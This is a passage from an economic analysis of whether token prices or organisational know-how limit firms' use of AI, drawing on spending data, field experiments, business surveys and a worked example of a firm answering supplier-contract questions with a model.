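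Spending by engineering teams supports the same conclusion. Kharazian found that it was lower in October than at its summer high, even though the teams were using more AI. At Ramp's average prices, a $1,500 cap covered 1.3 billion tokens in March and 2.7 billion in late October. If budgets had been keeping engineers from worthwhile work, they would have done more of it as prices fell, until they reached their caps again. Either they didn't have enough extra work worth doing, or their employers lowered the caps as prices fell, as Apple did.

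Kharazian also found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3%. Firms may have stopped leaving agents to run unattended over the weekend, which would save money whatever their reason. The fall could also simply reflect more users working office hours.

Price and skill are hard to separate here because higher bills gave firms a reason to learn which jobs a cheaper model could do. Under a flat fee, they gained nothing by working this out. Price seems to explain why firms acted when they did, and better matching of models to jobs helps explain how some firms spent less without doing less work.

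Records of completed work would be better than spending data for telling whether cost or know-how limits how deeply firms use AI. If cost is the limit, a firm that moves to metered billing should complete fewer jobs, many of its employees should reach their caps, and the lost work should return when tokens get cheaper. If know-how is the limit, the firm's token bill should fall while the number of completed jobs holds steady.

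Anthropic's customers moved to metered billing when they renewed their contracts, so the timing depended on when they had signed. This makes it possible to test whether cost or know-how is the binding constraint. Between January and September, a firm that renewed in January and a similar one that renewed in September had much the same know-how, but only the first paid for every token.

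## What know-how consists of, and what it changes when the price is the same

Researchers have tested the effect of know-how in experiments that gave everyone the same AI for free and varied what people knew about using it. Each experiment tested only part of know-how, so an example from one office comes first, to show how the parts work together.

### Answering questions about supplier contracts

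Suppose a maker of frozen meals has 1,200 contracts with suppliers, and its factories send the purchasing office 1,000 questions about them each month. About 600 are simple look-ups, such as how much notice the company must give to cancel a cleaning contract. Another 300 are about prices and penalties, such as whether the cardboard supplier may charge more from March. The other 100 are disputes, such as who pays for a lorryload of peas that arrived thawed. The office gives a model the signed contracts and has it answer every question. The model correctly answers 90% of the look-ups, 50% of the price and penalty questions and 20% of the disputes, or 71% of all the questions.

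The office has to find out which questions suit the model. If it sends the disputes to a lawyer instead, the success rate on the other 900 questions is 77%, although the model hasn't improved. People can easily misjudge which tasks suit a model. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which some consultants at Boston Consulting Group got access to GPT-4. On tasks designed to suit the model, they completed 12% more work, and the quality was 40% higher. On tasks designed to be beyond the model, having access to it made their work worse. Today's models could probably do much of what GPT-4 got wrong, so a firm has to find the limit again whenever it changes models.

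Most of the remaining mistakes come from missing context. The cardboard contract limits price rises to 3% a year, but an amendment on somebody's shared drive removed that limit, and the buyer later agreed by e-mail that the supplier would give two months' notice of any increase. Neither change appears in the signed contract. Once the office collects the amendments and e-mails and files them with the right contracts, the model gets 97% of look-ups and 85% of price questions right, or 93% overall. Some context isn't written down. Perhaps only the buyer knows that the supplier has never enforced its minimum order, so somebody has to ask them.

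The office can't know any of these percentages until it tests the model. A lawyer writes correct answers to 200 old questions, and the office compares the model's answers with them. It finds that most of the errors are in price questions. When a new or cheaper model comes out, the office can rerun the test and find out within a day whether to switch, which also helps it benefit from falling prices.

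With the test results, the office can decide who checks what. Suppose a specialist's check costs $4 and catches every error. A wrong look-up costs the company $50 on average, and a wrong price answer costs $2,000. An unchecked look-up then costs $1.50 in errors on average, which is less than the check. An unchecked price answer costs $300 on average, so the specialist checks all of those.

| What the office has done | Questions for the model | Success rate | Answers a person checks |
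|---|---|---|---|
| Given the model the signed contracts | 1,000 | 71% | 1,000 |
| Sent disputes to a lawyer | 900 | 77% | 900 |
| Added amendments and e-mails | 900 | 93% | 900 |
| Tested the model and stopped checking look-ups | 900 | 93% | 300 |

The last step saves the office $1,500 a month. Checking all 900 answers cost $3,600, whereas the office now spends $1,200 on checks and loses $900 to wrong look-ups. If each question uses 40,000 tokens, mostly contract text, a month's tokens cost about $20 at the average price Ramp's customers paid in October.

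So far the office has only made its old routine cheaper. A factory manager still e-mails the office, a clerk finds the contract, a specialist prepares a reply, and the head of purchasing approves it two days later. Writing the reply took only 20 minutes of those two days, so a model that writes it instantly hardly shortens the process. Nielsen points out in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that in a process with ten equally long steps, doubling the speed of one step saves only 5% of the total time. The company gains more if factory managers can ask the model look-up questions directly from the ordering system, and the specialist sees only the price questions, with the relevant clauses attached.

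The company has to settle permissions and liability before it lets them do that. If one factory's manager isn't supposed to know what another factory pays for sugar, the model must search only the contracts that the person asking is allowed to open. The company must also decide who is responsible if a manager cancels a contract because of a wrong answer. It might require a lawyer to sign every cancellation notice, which would make the model's errors much less expensive without making it more accurate.

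Anthropic suggests that a single barrier, such as data a firm can't access or a missing regulatory approval, may be enough to prevent adoption. It also gives low organisational barriers as one reason programming is the most common use of its models. A developer can usually start without the complicated approval process that using a model in medicine usually requires.

### How much context matters

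In a September 2025 report, Anthropic tried to measure the role of context across about 2,000 kinds of task. For each one, it compared the average length of API customers' inputs with the average length of the model's outputs. A task with 1% more input had about 0.38% more output, so a task with twice the input had about 30% more output.

Anthropic treats output length as a rough measure of a task's complexity. Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task needs. If they still send long inputs for complex tasks, those tasks probably need a lot of context. Programmers usually have this context ready because a company's code sits in one place, but a sales strategy for an important customer may depend on things only the account managers know. Anthropic infers that some firms will have to modernise their data and collect what their employees know, at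 considerable cost, before they can use AI for complex work.

The correlation is weak support for this inference, though the inference is plausible. It compares different tasks, so it can't show that a firm gets better results on the same task by supplying more context. Translating a long document, for example, requires a long input and produces a long output, however simple the document is. Input length also explains only 29% of the variation in output length. Anthropic concludes that complex tasks need "disproportionately more context", but its own figures imply that a task with 1% more output had on average only about 0.77% more input, because the slopes in the two directions of a simple regression multiply to the share of variation explained.

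The data also leave out the firms that matter most here, because a firm that couldn't gather the context for a task probably never sent the task to the API. Some of the pattern may come from the models, since Anthropic notes that some of them perform worse on very long inputs. Anthropic also charges for every token of context, so it has a commercial interest in customers blaming their own records rather than its models or prices. A better test would give a model the same questions with and without a firm's scattered records and compare how many it answers correctly.

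### Do users get better with practice?

If know-how takes time to build, experienced users should get better results than new ones from the same product. Anthropic (2026) looked for this in a week of conversations from February, comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users were seven percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and their tasks tended to require more education. They were also more likely to go back and forth with the model and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction.

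Experienced users' conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often than those of less experienced users, partly because the two groups brought different tasks. Within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap was about three points. When Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, the gap was about four points.

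These adjustments rule out some kinds of selection but not the most worrying ones. People who signed up early may be more technically skilled, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before February, which would leave the more successful users in the experienced group. Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded, which is not the same as a manager accepting the work. Following the same people from their first week would separate practice from selection much better, and Anthropic expects it can do something like this as its data accumulate.

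A four-point gap in success rates is valuable even if only part of it comes from practice. In the earlier example of a firm with 100,000 cases a year, turning an error into a success was worth $7, so raising the success rate by four points would be worth $0.28 a case, not far below the $0.36 saved by the 90% price cut. Practice at writing requests is also only a small part of know-how, since it doesn't help a firm find a missing amendment or change who approves a reply.

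Firms also use AI more over time, but learning may not be the reason. *How Organizations Use AI* reports that organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 produced about four times as many output tokens by March 2026. If each firm had been learning at its own pace, growth should have depended on how long it had been a customer. Instead, use accelerated in early 2026 at firms that had adopted at different times, which better models or new features would explain more easily than learning.

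### Start-ups with free credits

*Mapping AI into Production* provides the best evidence that know-how matters at a given price, from an experiment with 515 start-ups. According to Nielsen, every start-up in the three-month programme received about $25,000 of API credits and three hours of technical training a week. Even at the highest average price Ramp recorded in 2026, those credits would buy about 22 billion tokens, and the median team had four people, so price can hardly have limited what most of them tried.

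The two groups differed only in what they studied in a separate weekly one-hour workshop. The control group learned general methods for start-ups, such as how to test a business idea. The treated group studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI, with diagrams of the process before and after. One was FazeShift, which handles payments that customers owe businesses. Clerks normally do this work in eight steps, copying data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift gave all eight steps to AI and left people to handle only the exceptions.

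The treated start-ups found 8.8 uses for AI on average, compared with 6.1 in the control group. They completed 12% more tasks, were 11 percentage points more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff than the control group. Prompting and programming skills don't explain these differences, since both groups had the same training, and founders without a technical background benefited too. The treated group had learned where they might use AI and how to reorganize work around it.

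A typical start-up gained much less than the near-doubling of revenue suggests, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. Some of the sums were also small. One of the experiment's success stories went from nothing to $40,000 of revenue with four customers. Founders who hear about AI every week may also be quicker to count something as a use of it, although that wouldn't bring them more paying customers.

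The experiment shows that know-how makes a large difference when tokens are practically free. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, presents it as evidence that neither the cost of the technology nor a lack of skills is what ultimately holds firms back. The experiment can't show this, because every start-up got credits and training. Comparing know-how with cost would also require start-ups that paid the full price, some with the workshops and some without.

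### The same assistant in different hands

Employees of established firms also use the same free tool to very different degrees. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers in many industries. Half of them, chosen at random, received an AI assistant inside the software they already used for e-mail, documents and meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, found that 38% of workers with a licence used the assistant in an average week, with averages for individual firms ranging from 9% to 75%.

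The workers paid nothing, so price can't explain why most of them didn't use the assistant in a typical week, or why some firms used it eight times as much as others. Know-how is only one possible explanation. Each firm chose which employees to enter, and most kept their highest-priority workers out because each participant had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. A firm that entered people with few meetings and e-mails would show low use however well it was run. The assistant also relied on much weaker models than today's, and some workers may have tried it and sensibly given up.

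Some kinds of instruction do more harm than good. Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool and varied how they used it. Their study, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, found that employees who had to follow a set procedure for using the tool in pairs wrote far fewer documents, and worse ones, than those who used it as they liked. Training that presented the AI as a partner in thinking was associated with better work, but only among the best documents. A rule that everybody must use AI in a particular way may look like know-how to a manager but mostly take up time.

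People who get AI without the judgement to use it well can end up worse off, as an older experiment in Kenya shows. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs a business adviser that ran on GPT-4. Bick and colleagues report that revenue rose by 15% among high performers and fell by 10% among low performers. The two groups received similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it. A lower price could not have helped the low performers, because the adviser was already free. Newer models probably make fewer bad suggestions, so the harm might be smaller now, but entrepreneurs would still have to choose among the good ones.

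### Employers who encourage AI use

Workers in rich countries can buy the same AI for about the same price. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version is free in both. But Bick and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in early 2026 and found that 43% of Americans used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. Wage differences can't explain much of this gap, because although an hour saved is worth less where wages are lower, $20 a month is a small expense in all of these countries.

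Differences in occupation, industry, firm size, age, education and sex account for 55% of the average gap. When Bick and colleagues also included whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, they could account for almost all of it. The figures below are for workers with no AI training.

| What the employer does | Share of workers who use AI |
|---|---|
| Neither encourages AI use nor provides a tool | 10% |
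| Provides a tool but doesn't encourage its use | 21% |
| Encourages AI use but provides no tool | 47% |

When an employer provides a tool, it is partly a price cut for the worker. In this survey, encouragement was associated with a much larger difference in use than a free tool was. However, the comparison is weak evidence about expensive uses. Workers whose employer didn't provide a tool could use a free chatbot, so the price cut was small, and few would have been running agents that cost thousands of dollars a month.

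Encouragement may also be a result of AI use rather than its cause. Employers have more reason to encourage AI where the work suits it, and workers who already use AI may be more likely to notice a message from management about it. The survey doesn't show what encouragement consists of. American workers were less likely than Europeans to say they didn't use AI because they had never heard of it or because it was no use for their job, so employers may be helping by pointing out where it is useful, which would be much like what the start-ups learned in their workshops.

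Better-managed firms were more likely to encourage workers to use AI. Bick and colleagues scored management by asking workers whether their employer rewarded good performance, based promotions on it and dealt with poor performance. AI use was 9.6 percentage points higher where the score was one standard deviation higher. This link disappeared after they adjusted for encouragement, tools and training, which suggests that good management affects AI use mainly through those three things. In official British figures for 2023, 20% of the best-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth.

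*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that European workers also took up generative AI faster where employers trained them, gave them a say in how they worked and had built digital tools into the job. But the best single predictor of differences between countries was how many people spent almost all their working time at a computer. Even with equally good managers, a bakery and a bank would use different amounts of AI because their staff do different amounts of computer work.

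### Would well-run firms do better anyway?

Well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and to do well whatever they adopt. If that fully explains the results of these comparisons, teaching other firms about AI would achieve little.

The start-up experiment is the best answer because it randomly assigned which start-ups saw the case studies. The two groups should have been about equally well run at the beginning, so general quality can't account for the differences at the end. The gains from an hour a week of examples also weren't strongly concentrated among start-ups that had been ahead before the programme.

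Studies of existing firms can address only part of the objection. *Organizational Technology Ladders* compares firms with similar exposure to generative AI, meaning the technology could in principle do a similar amount of their work. Among these, firms with more technical skill and managerial capacity in 2022 were more likely to look for staff with generative AI skills. Having more suitable work can't explain this difference, as far as the exposure measure captures suitability, but a general tendency to try new things early might.

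*How Organizations Use AI* gives the objection some support. It measures organisational capital by companies' past spending on selling, general and administrative costs. Leaving out technology and other research-intensive industries halved the link between organisational capital and adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise, and the link was no longer statistically significant. Part of the original result may therefore reflect how technology companies differ from other companies. The link between adoption and past research spending remained.

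Bick and colleagues checked whether output per hour had always grown faster in European industries that now use a lot of AI. After allowing for general differences between countries and between industries, they found no clear relationship between an industry's AI use and this growth in 2015–2019, before generative AI, but a positive one in 2022–2024. This makes it less likely that the heavy users were growing faster all along, although industries are much broader than firms and something else may have changed after 2019.

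The objection is probably right about part of the gap between firms, but it doesn't support the price explanation. If a company uses AI well because its managers are good at reorganising work, a badly run competitor won't gain that ability when tokens get cheaper. The objection matters more for how quickly the competitor could catch up, because learning where AI is useful may take weeks, while improving a firm's management can take years.

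### Hiring, advice and ready-made software

A firm that lacks know-how can try to hire it. Pulito and colleagues found that, in the Danish data, firms with more university graduates from fields other than science and engineering were more likely to adopt generative AI. But the make-up of the workforce mattered much less after adoption, so hiring may help a firm start using AI more than it helps the firm expand that use.

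New staff can bring skill with the tools, but they don't know the firm. In *How Organizations Use AI*, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. A recent graduate in the purchasing office might be the best at using the model, but the buyer knows about the e-mail to the cardboard supplier. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) attribute AI's productivity gains to lasting, firm-specific knowledge that workers acquire on the job. On that account, someone hired for AI skills becomes fully useful only after learning how the firm works.

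The start-up workshops brought in examples from other companies, which is part of what a consultant sells. They suggest that outsiders can quickly help a firm see where AI might fit. The retailer's experience with its pair procedure suggests that outsiders can also impose habits that make the work worse.

The evidence on training is mixed. Bick and colleagues found that AI training didn't predict more use after adjusting for encouragement and tools, but *From Exposure to Adoption* lists general training among the things that speed up use. Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, has registered a trial that should help settle this. About 10,000 employees of a large European bank will receive AI training, e-mails with suggested uses, both or neither.

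Ready-made software can spread know-how faster than training people can. Anthropic compared people who used its models in a chat window or its office assistant, Cowork, with people who used Claude Code. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single instruction. Claude Code users generally handed over more decisions even when both groups used the same model. This may be partly because they are more technical, but the product's design probably matters too.

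Many start-ups now sell know-how in this form. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, find that start-ups built around AI do without large teams of office workers mainly by building AI into their product, rather than by adding AI tools to their existing work. Customers of these firms pay for the model and for much of the work of making it useful.

The frozen-meals company could save months of work by buying a contract-management product that comes with a tested model, permission settings and a screen where factory managers can ask questions. But the product's maker doesn't have the amendment on the shared drive or the buyer's e-mail, and can't decide who should sign a cancellation notice. If the company installs the product without adding those documents and making that decision, it will still get wrong answers about cardboard prices.

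## What firms say is holding them back

Statistics offices and central banks have asked thousands of firms why they don't use AI, or don't use it more. Managers cite missing expertise or a lack of suitable work more often than cost, which seems to favour the know-how explanation. But the percentages depend heavily on which firms were asked, and the reasons managers give may not reliably predict what their firms would do if prices fell.

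### Who gets the question

Eurostat asks firms why they don't use AI only if they have considered using it. These firms could give several reasons, and in 2025, 70.3% said they lacked the relevant expertise, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis of Eurostat's database by the AI Council, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Share of firms that had considered it | Share of all firms |
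|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | about 6% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | about 6% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 17.8% | about 2% |

The right-hand column is much smaller because only 11.1% of firms with ten or more employees had considered AI without adopting it. About 20% were using AI, and about 69% had never considered it. Eurostat therefore has no data on why about six in seven of the firms that don't use AI haven't adopted it.

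The smaller percentages are easy to misread. Only about 2% of medium-sized and large firms called AI not useful, but firms that had never considered using it had no chance to give that answer. Markeviciute nevertheless concludes from this figure, in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, that most companies see AI's potential value.

In the same article, 5.7% of firms with 50 to 249 employees said the costs seemed too high, and 10.5% said they lacked expertise. For larger firms the figures were 5.5% and 10.3%. In both groups, a little over half as many firms cited cost as cited a lack of expertise. If small firms answered in the same proportions, about 38% of the firms that had considered AI and not adopted it thought it cost too much. Cost is a common complaint among such firms, though it ranks below expertise, legal uncertainty and privacy.

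The American question went to a much wider group of firms. In the questionnaire for its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the Census Bureau asked firms why they didn't plan to use AI in the next six months and let them tick any of ten reasons or write in another. The question went both to firms that didn't expect to use AI and to firms that didn't know, so some undecided managers had to explain a decision they hadn't made. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI, which leaves nearly four fifths to give reasons.

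Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that 63% of the state's firms with no plans to use AI said it wasn't applicable to their business. About 22% said they didn't know enough about what AI can do, and about as many had concerns about privacy or security. Only 7% called AI too expensive, and 6% said they lacked skilled workers. The state's results closely match the nation's. As a rough share of all firms, about half consider AI inapplicable and about one in 20 considers it too expensive.

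The 6% of American firms that report a lack of skilled workers and the 70% of European firms that report a lack of expertise are not directly comparable. The Census Bureau's respondents include firms that have never considered AI, which have little reason to worry about skills. The Bureau also splits know-how across several answers. A firm that can't see what AI could do for it might tick "lack of knowledge", while one that has chosen a task but has nobody to connect the model might tick "lack of skilled workforce". A European firm would probably tick "lack of relevant expertise" in either case.

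In December 2025, the European Central Bank asked 4,614 firms in 12 euro-area countries for their two main reasons for not using AI or not using it more. It left out only firms that already made significant use of AI, about 7% of the total. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that a lack of AI skills was the most common answer, at 25%. Incompatibility with existing systems and concerns about data, privacy or ethics followed at 19% each. Another 16% of answers were that AI wasn't useful, 13% that the firm distrusted its results, and 9% that the costs exceeded the expected benefits.

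Each firm could give two reasons, but these shares add up to only 101%, so they seem to be shares of all the reasons given rather than of firms. If every firm gave two, half of them named skills and 18% named cost.

### Firms that haven't started and firms that want to do more

Almost two thirds of the firms that answered the Central Bank's question already used AI a little or moderately. In *Adopting and investing in AI*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) counted only the non-users and found a different main reason: 30% said AI wasn't useful to them. About 20% each named a lack of skills and incompatible systems. Together, the two sets of results roughly indicate how the light and moderate users answered.

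| Main reasons, euro area, December 2025 | Non-users | Light and moderate users (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not useful | 30% | about 9% |
| Lack of AI skills | about 20% | about 27% |
| Incompatible systems | about 20% | about 19% |

Firms that already use AI are far less likely to doubt that it is useful, and somewhat more likely to complain about a lack of skills. The right-hand column assumes that users and non-users gave the same number of reasons per firm, and that both publications counted the answers in the same way. It would take a large error in these assumptions to reverse the pattern. A firm may need one kind of know-how to see where AI fits and another to make it work there. But the users may also have had work better suited to AI from the beginning.

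Large firms, like the users, rarely said that AI wasn't useful (8% of their answers, compared with 23% for firms with fewer than ten employees). Venture-backed firms, which are common among the heaviest spenders on Ramp, complained mostly about skills (39%) and incompatible systems (31%), and hardly any distrusted AI's results. The sample contained few venture-backed firms, so their exact figures are unreliable.

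DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey of 3,500 British firms for the government's technology department, found that 54% of firms using AI felt ready to use it more, while only 34% of those planning to adopt it felt ready to do so. Experience probably explains some of that gap, though firms that were readier to begin with may simply have started sooner.

Of the British adopters, 71% said they had considered AI for about a year before deploying it. One year was the shortest period in the published results, so this group may include firms that decided within weeks. But if a year is typical, the price cuts of July 2026 would bring in few new firms before mid-2027.

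None of these questions went to the firms most likely to find tokens too expensive. Eurostat and the Census Bureau asked firms why they don't use AI, and the Central Bank excluded significant users. A company such as Uber, which caps its AI spending, would have had no chance to cite cost. The surveys are therefore evidence about what keeps firms from starting to use AI or expanding from a low level, but they can't show whether price limits the heaviest users.

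### Do complaints go with low use?

Cette and colleagues tested whether industries use less AI when more of their firms give a particular reason for not using it. They used Eurostat's results for 24 industries in 15 countries in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. This gave them 1,400 observations, each for one industry in one country and year, such as Danish construction in 2024. For each observation, they compared the share of firms using at least three types of AI, such as text mining or image recognition, with the share giving each of eight reasons for not using AI.

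Cette and colleagues put the reasons firms give into three groups. The first, cost, contains only one reason, that the costs "seem too high". The second, mismatch, covers a lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible systems and AI not being useful to the firm. The third covers legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy. For each of the two larger groups, they combined the reasons into one index, the weighted average that captures the most variation between industries. Their estimates control for lasting differences between countries and between industries, and for other influences such as computer training, employment law and the age of the workforce.

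| Link with using three or more types of AI | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.111* | 0.015 | −0.011 |
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.160* | 0.072 | −0.014 |
| Mismatch | 0.028 | −0.271* | −0.122* |

The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely observations are spread, and an asterisk marks those that differ clearly from zero. The −0.122 for mismatch means that where such complaints are one standard deviation more common, the share of firms using three or more types of AI is 0.122 standard deviations lower. That is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 7.6%.

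Until 2024, industries with more complaints about cost or the law used less AI, while mismatch had no visible link with use. In 2025, only mismatch had a clear link with low use. Cette and colleagues think that firms at first worried about the cost and legality of a new technology, but that once more firms had adopted it, the main constraint became a lack of the expertise, data and systems to use it productively.

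The evidence that mismatch became more important is fairly good. The evidence that cost became less important is weaker, because the 2025 estimate for cost has a standard error of 0.064 and a plausible range of about −0.11 to 0.14, which extends almost exactly to the earlier estimate. Eurostat also added generative AI to its list of technologies in 2025. A firm with a single chatbot might tick generative AI, language generation and text mining, so reporting three types of AI was weaker evidence of extensive use in 2025 than before. This may explain some of the change between the two periods.

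It is also unclear which part of mismatch matters. When Cette and colleagues entered its four reasons separately, none had a clear link of its own, because industries with more complaints about one tend to have more about the others. The estimates for expertise (−0.071) and incompatible systems (−0.063) were the largest, while the estimate for AI not being useful was practically zero.

"Not useful" may not belong with the other three reasons. It correlates only modestly with them (0.33 to 0.40), while they correlate more strongly with each other (0.66 to 0.78). After adjusting for how much firms in an industry complain in general, "not useful" is most closely associated with "too costly". That makes sense if some managers use either answer to mean that AI isn't worth the money.

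The complaints are also hard to interpret because using AI can change their number. As firms try AI, more of them discover that they lack the skills for it, which would make missing skills look less harmful than they are. But only firms that don't use AI can give Eurostat a reason for not using it, so firms that adopt AI drop out of the group that can complain. Industries with high use would therefore tend to have fewer complaints, even if the problems firms complain about held nobody back.

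To test for reverse causation, Cette and colleagues replaced each industry's complaints with a prediction based on average complaints in other countries. Danish builders' use of AI can hardly affect what firms elsewhere complain about, so this removes most of the local feedback. The results didn't change. The test works less well if an industry adopted AI across Europe at the same time, since that could change complaints in every country. Cette and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation needs more work.

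There is also evidence that doesn't depend on managers' opinions. Industries that had invested more in management and organisation before 2021 used more AI (0.180), as did those with more computer training and specialists (0.195). Both links are stronger than the one between AI use and all eight complaints combined (−0.135). The investments came before most of the adoption, but these industries may have been quicker to adopt new technology for other reasons.

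### What a stated reason can hide

Managers who have never tried to buy AI may have little idea what it costs, so their answers could make cost look more or less important than it is. The owner of a roofing firm might tick "too expensive" because he thinks AI means a $50,000 custom system, when a $20-a-month chat subscription would do for writing quotations. Another owner might leave the box blank because he has heard that chatbots are free, without realizing that somebody will have to check every quotation. Eurostat's wording, that the costs "seem too high", encourages this sort of guess.

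A complaint about skills may be a complaint about the cost of hiring. Suppose two packaging companies would each need an engineer at $150,000 a year to run a system that uses $2,000 of tokens. One manager says the company lacks expertise and the other says AI costs too much, though both face the same problem. Cette and colleagues warn that this kind of overlap may make cost seem a less common obstacle than it is. But even if every complaint about skills were about money, cheaper tokens would resolve few of them. In this example, halving the price of tokens would save each company only $1,000.

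Money seems to matter more than firms' answers about cost suggest. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms financing themselves from internal funds were 8.7 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms in the same industry, country and size class, and firms with subsidised bank loans were 7.2 points more likely. Firms with money to spare may also be better run, so this doesn't prove that a lack of finance holds the others back. If it does, firms probably need the money mainly for software, staff and training, since a few chat subscriptions cost too little to require a loan.

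Complaints can also become more common because more firms are considering AI. Denmark has the highest AI use in the European Union, yet 15.4% of its medium-sized firms said a lack of expertise kept them from using AI, compared with 10.5% across the Union. In Bulgaria, where few firms use AI, only 3.6% of all firms with ten or more employees gave this reason. That share is low because few Bulgarian firms had considered AI. Among those that had, 72.7% cited a lack of expertise.

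Cette and colleagues found that the share of all firms citing a lack of expertise rose more between 2021 and 2025 than the share citing any other obstacle. Among firms that had considered AI, however, the share barely changed, from 70.9% in 2024 to 70.3% in 2025. So at least some of the rise probably came from more firms considering AI, rather than from expertise becoming scarcer.

Low prices may have kept complaints about cost down. Only about 4% of firms in Cette and colleagues' data named cost, and that share stayed roughly stable while other complaints grew. Cette and colleagues suggest that suppliers may have been selling AI below cost to win customers. All of these surveys took place before most large customers moved to metered billing in the spring of 2026, so more firms might name cost today. Price could become the binding constraint later, but few non-users felt held back by the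 prices they faced in 2025.

The number of firms that name an obstacle also doesn't show how serious it is. In the British survey, the most common obstacles were a lack of identified need and limited skills. But 76% of the firms that named high costs called them a significant barrier, a higher share than for any other obstacle except ethical concerns (80%). A price cut might therefore have a large effect on a small number of firms. When interviewers asked what would help, firms suggested government funding, training, clearer rules and examples of successful uses.

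Legal uncertainty doesn't fit neatly under cost or know-how, because neither lower prices nor more learning can settle an ambiguous law. But some of the uncertainty comes from firms lacking information about the law as it stands. Under the European Commission's guidance of November 2025, a firm whose staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements had to tell those staff about risks such as invented facts. The AI Council at BCCI points out that this duty wasn't among those for which the European Union's AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million, so a manager who feared such a fine for an advertisement needed a short explanation more than a change in the law.

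American firms most often say that AI isn't applicable to their business, and this is the hardest answer to interpret. It may be true of many firms, but at others the manager may not know what AI can do. In North Carolina, 23% of firms said their employees used AI tools, but only 19% said the business used AI in any of its functions, so some managers may have called AI inapplicable while their own staff were using it. In the British interviews, one manager with no current plans to use AI had a use in mind, recording epidemiological and statistical data, but was still "figuring out how it's done".

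Few firms that have looked into AI dismiss it as useless. Among European firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, only 17.8% said it wasn't useful, while 63% of North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI said it wasn't applicable. Looking into AI may change managers' minds, or perhaps only managers with a likely use for it investigate. To find out which, researchers would have to persuade a random selection of uninterested firms to look into AI and then ask them again.

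The European Central Bank's survey included a limited test of whether information changes firms' AI investment plans. Interviewers asked firms what share of similar firms in their country had invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, and the average guess was 18 percentage points below the true share. The interviewers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the correct figure. According to Ferrando and colleagues, those firms planned to put nearly two percentage points more of their investment into AI over the next year than the other firms did. The average planned share was 9%.

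These were only plans, and some firms may have raised them for fear of falling behind rather than because they had found a good use for AI. Still, seeing a single statistic changed what firms planned to do, even though it didn't lower any price or teach anyone a skill. None of the surveys lists being unaware of competitors' AI use as a reason for not using AI, and a firm that was unaware of it couldn't have reported that as its reason.

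## Other explanations: model ability, relevance and scarce computing

A firm can have money and know-how and still use little AI. The models may not be good enough for its work, the work may include little that a model could do, or suppliers may have too little computing capacity to serve everyone who would pay. If one of these is the binding constraint, neither cheaper tokens nor better staff training will change much.

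### The argument from hiring

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that firms use little AI because the models lack ability. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, thinks that people who blame the slow spread of new technology are making excuses for the models. The argument has four steps:

1. Firms absorb skilled newcomers quickly. Patel quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that experienced, entrepreneurial immigrants join a new economy almost at once.
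2. Firms could absorb a model that learned on the job as people do even more easily. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies could share what they learned. The employer would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because every new copy would be the same as one it had already vetted.
3. Firms haven't absorbed today's models in this way. If they had, they would be spending trillions of dollars a year on tokens, since office workers earn tens of trillions.
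4. Today's models must therefore lack abilities that human workers have, above all the ability to learn on the job.

Patel illustrates the missing ability with a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told the biologist that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building one training process for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. A person can learn such tasks from a few words of correction.

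The argument gives good reason to think that today's models are unlike new employees, but not that know-how is unimportant. A new buyer at the frozen-meals company would ask around and hear about the missing contract amendment. A model that doesn't ask needs somebody to file the amendment for it, so the company needs know-how partly because the model lacks ability. Either a better model or better filing would help. The start-ups that studied other firms' use of AI found more uses for the models they already had, which couldn't have happened if ability were the only limit. Ability alone also can't explain why some firms use far more AI than others, because they can all buy the same models.

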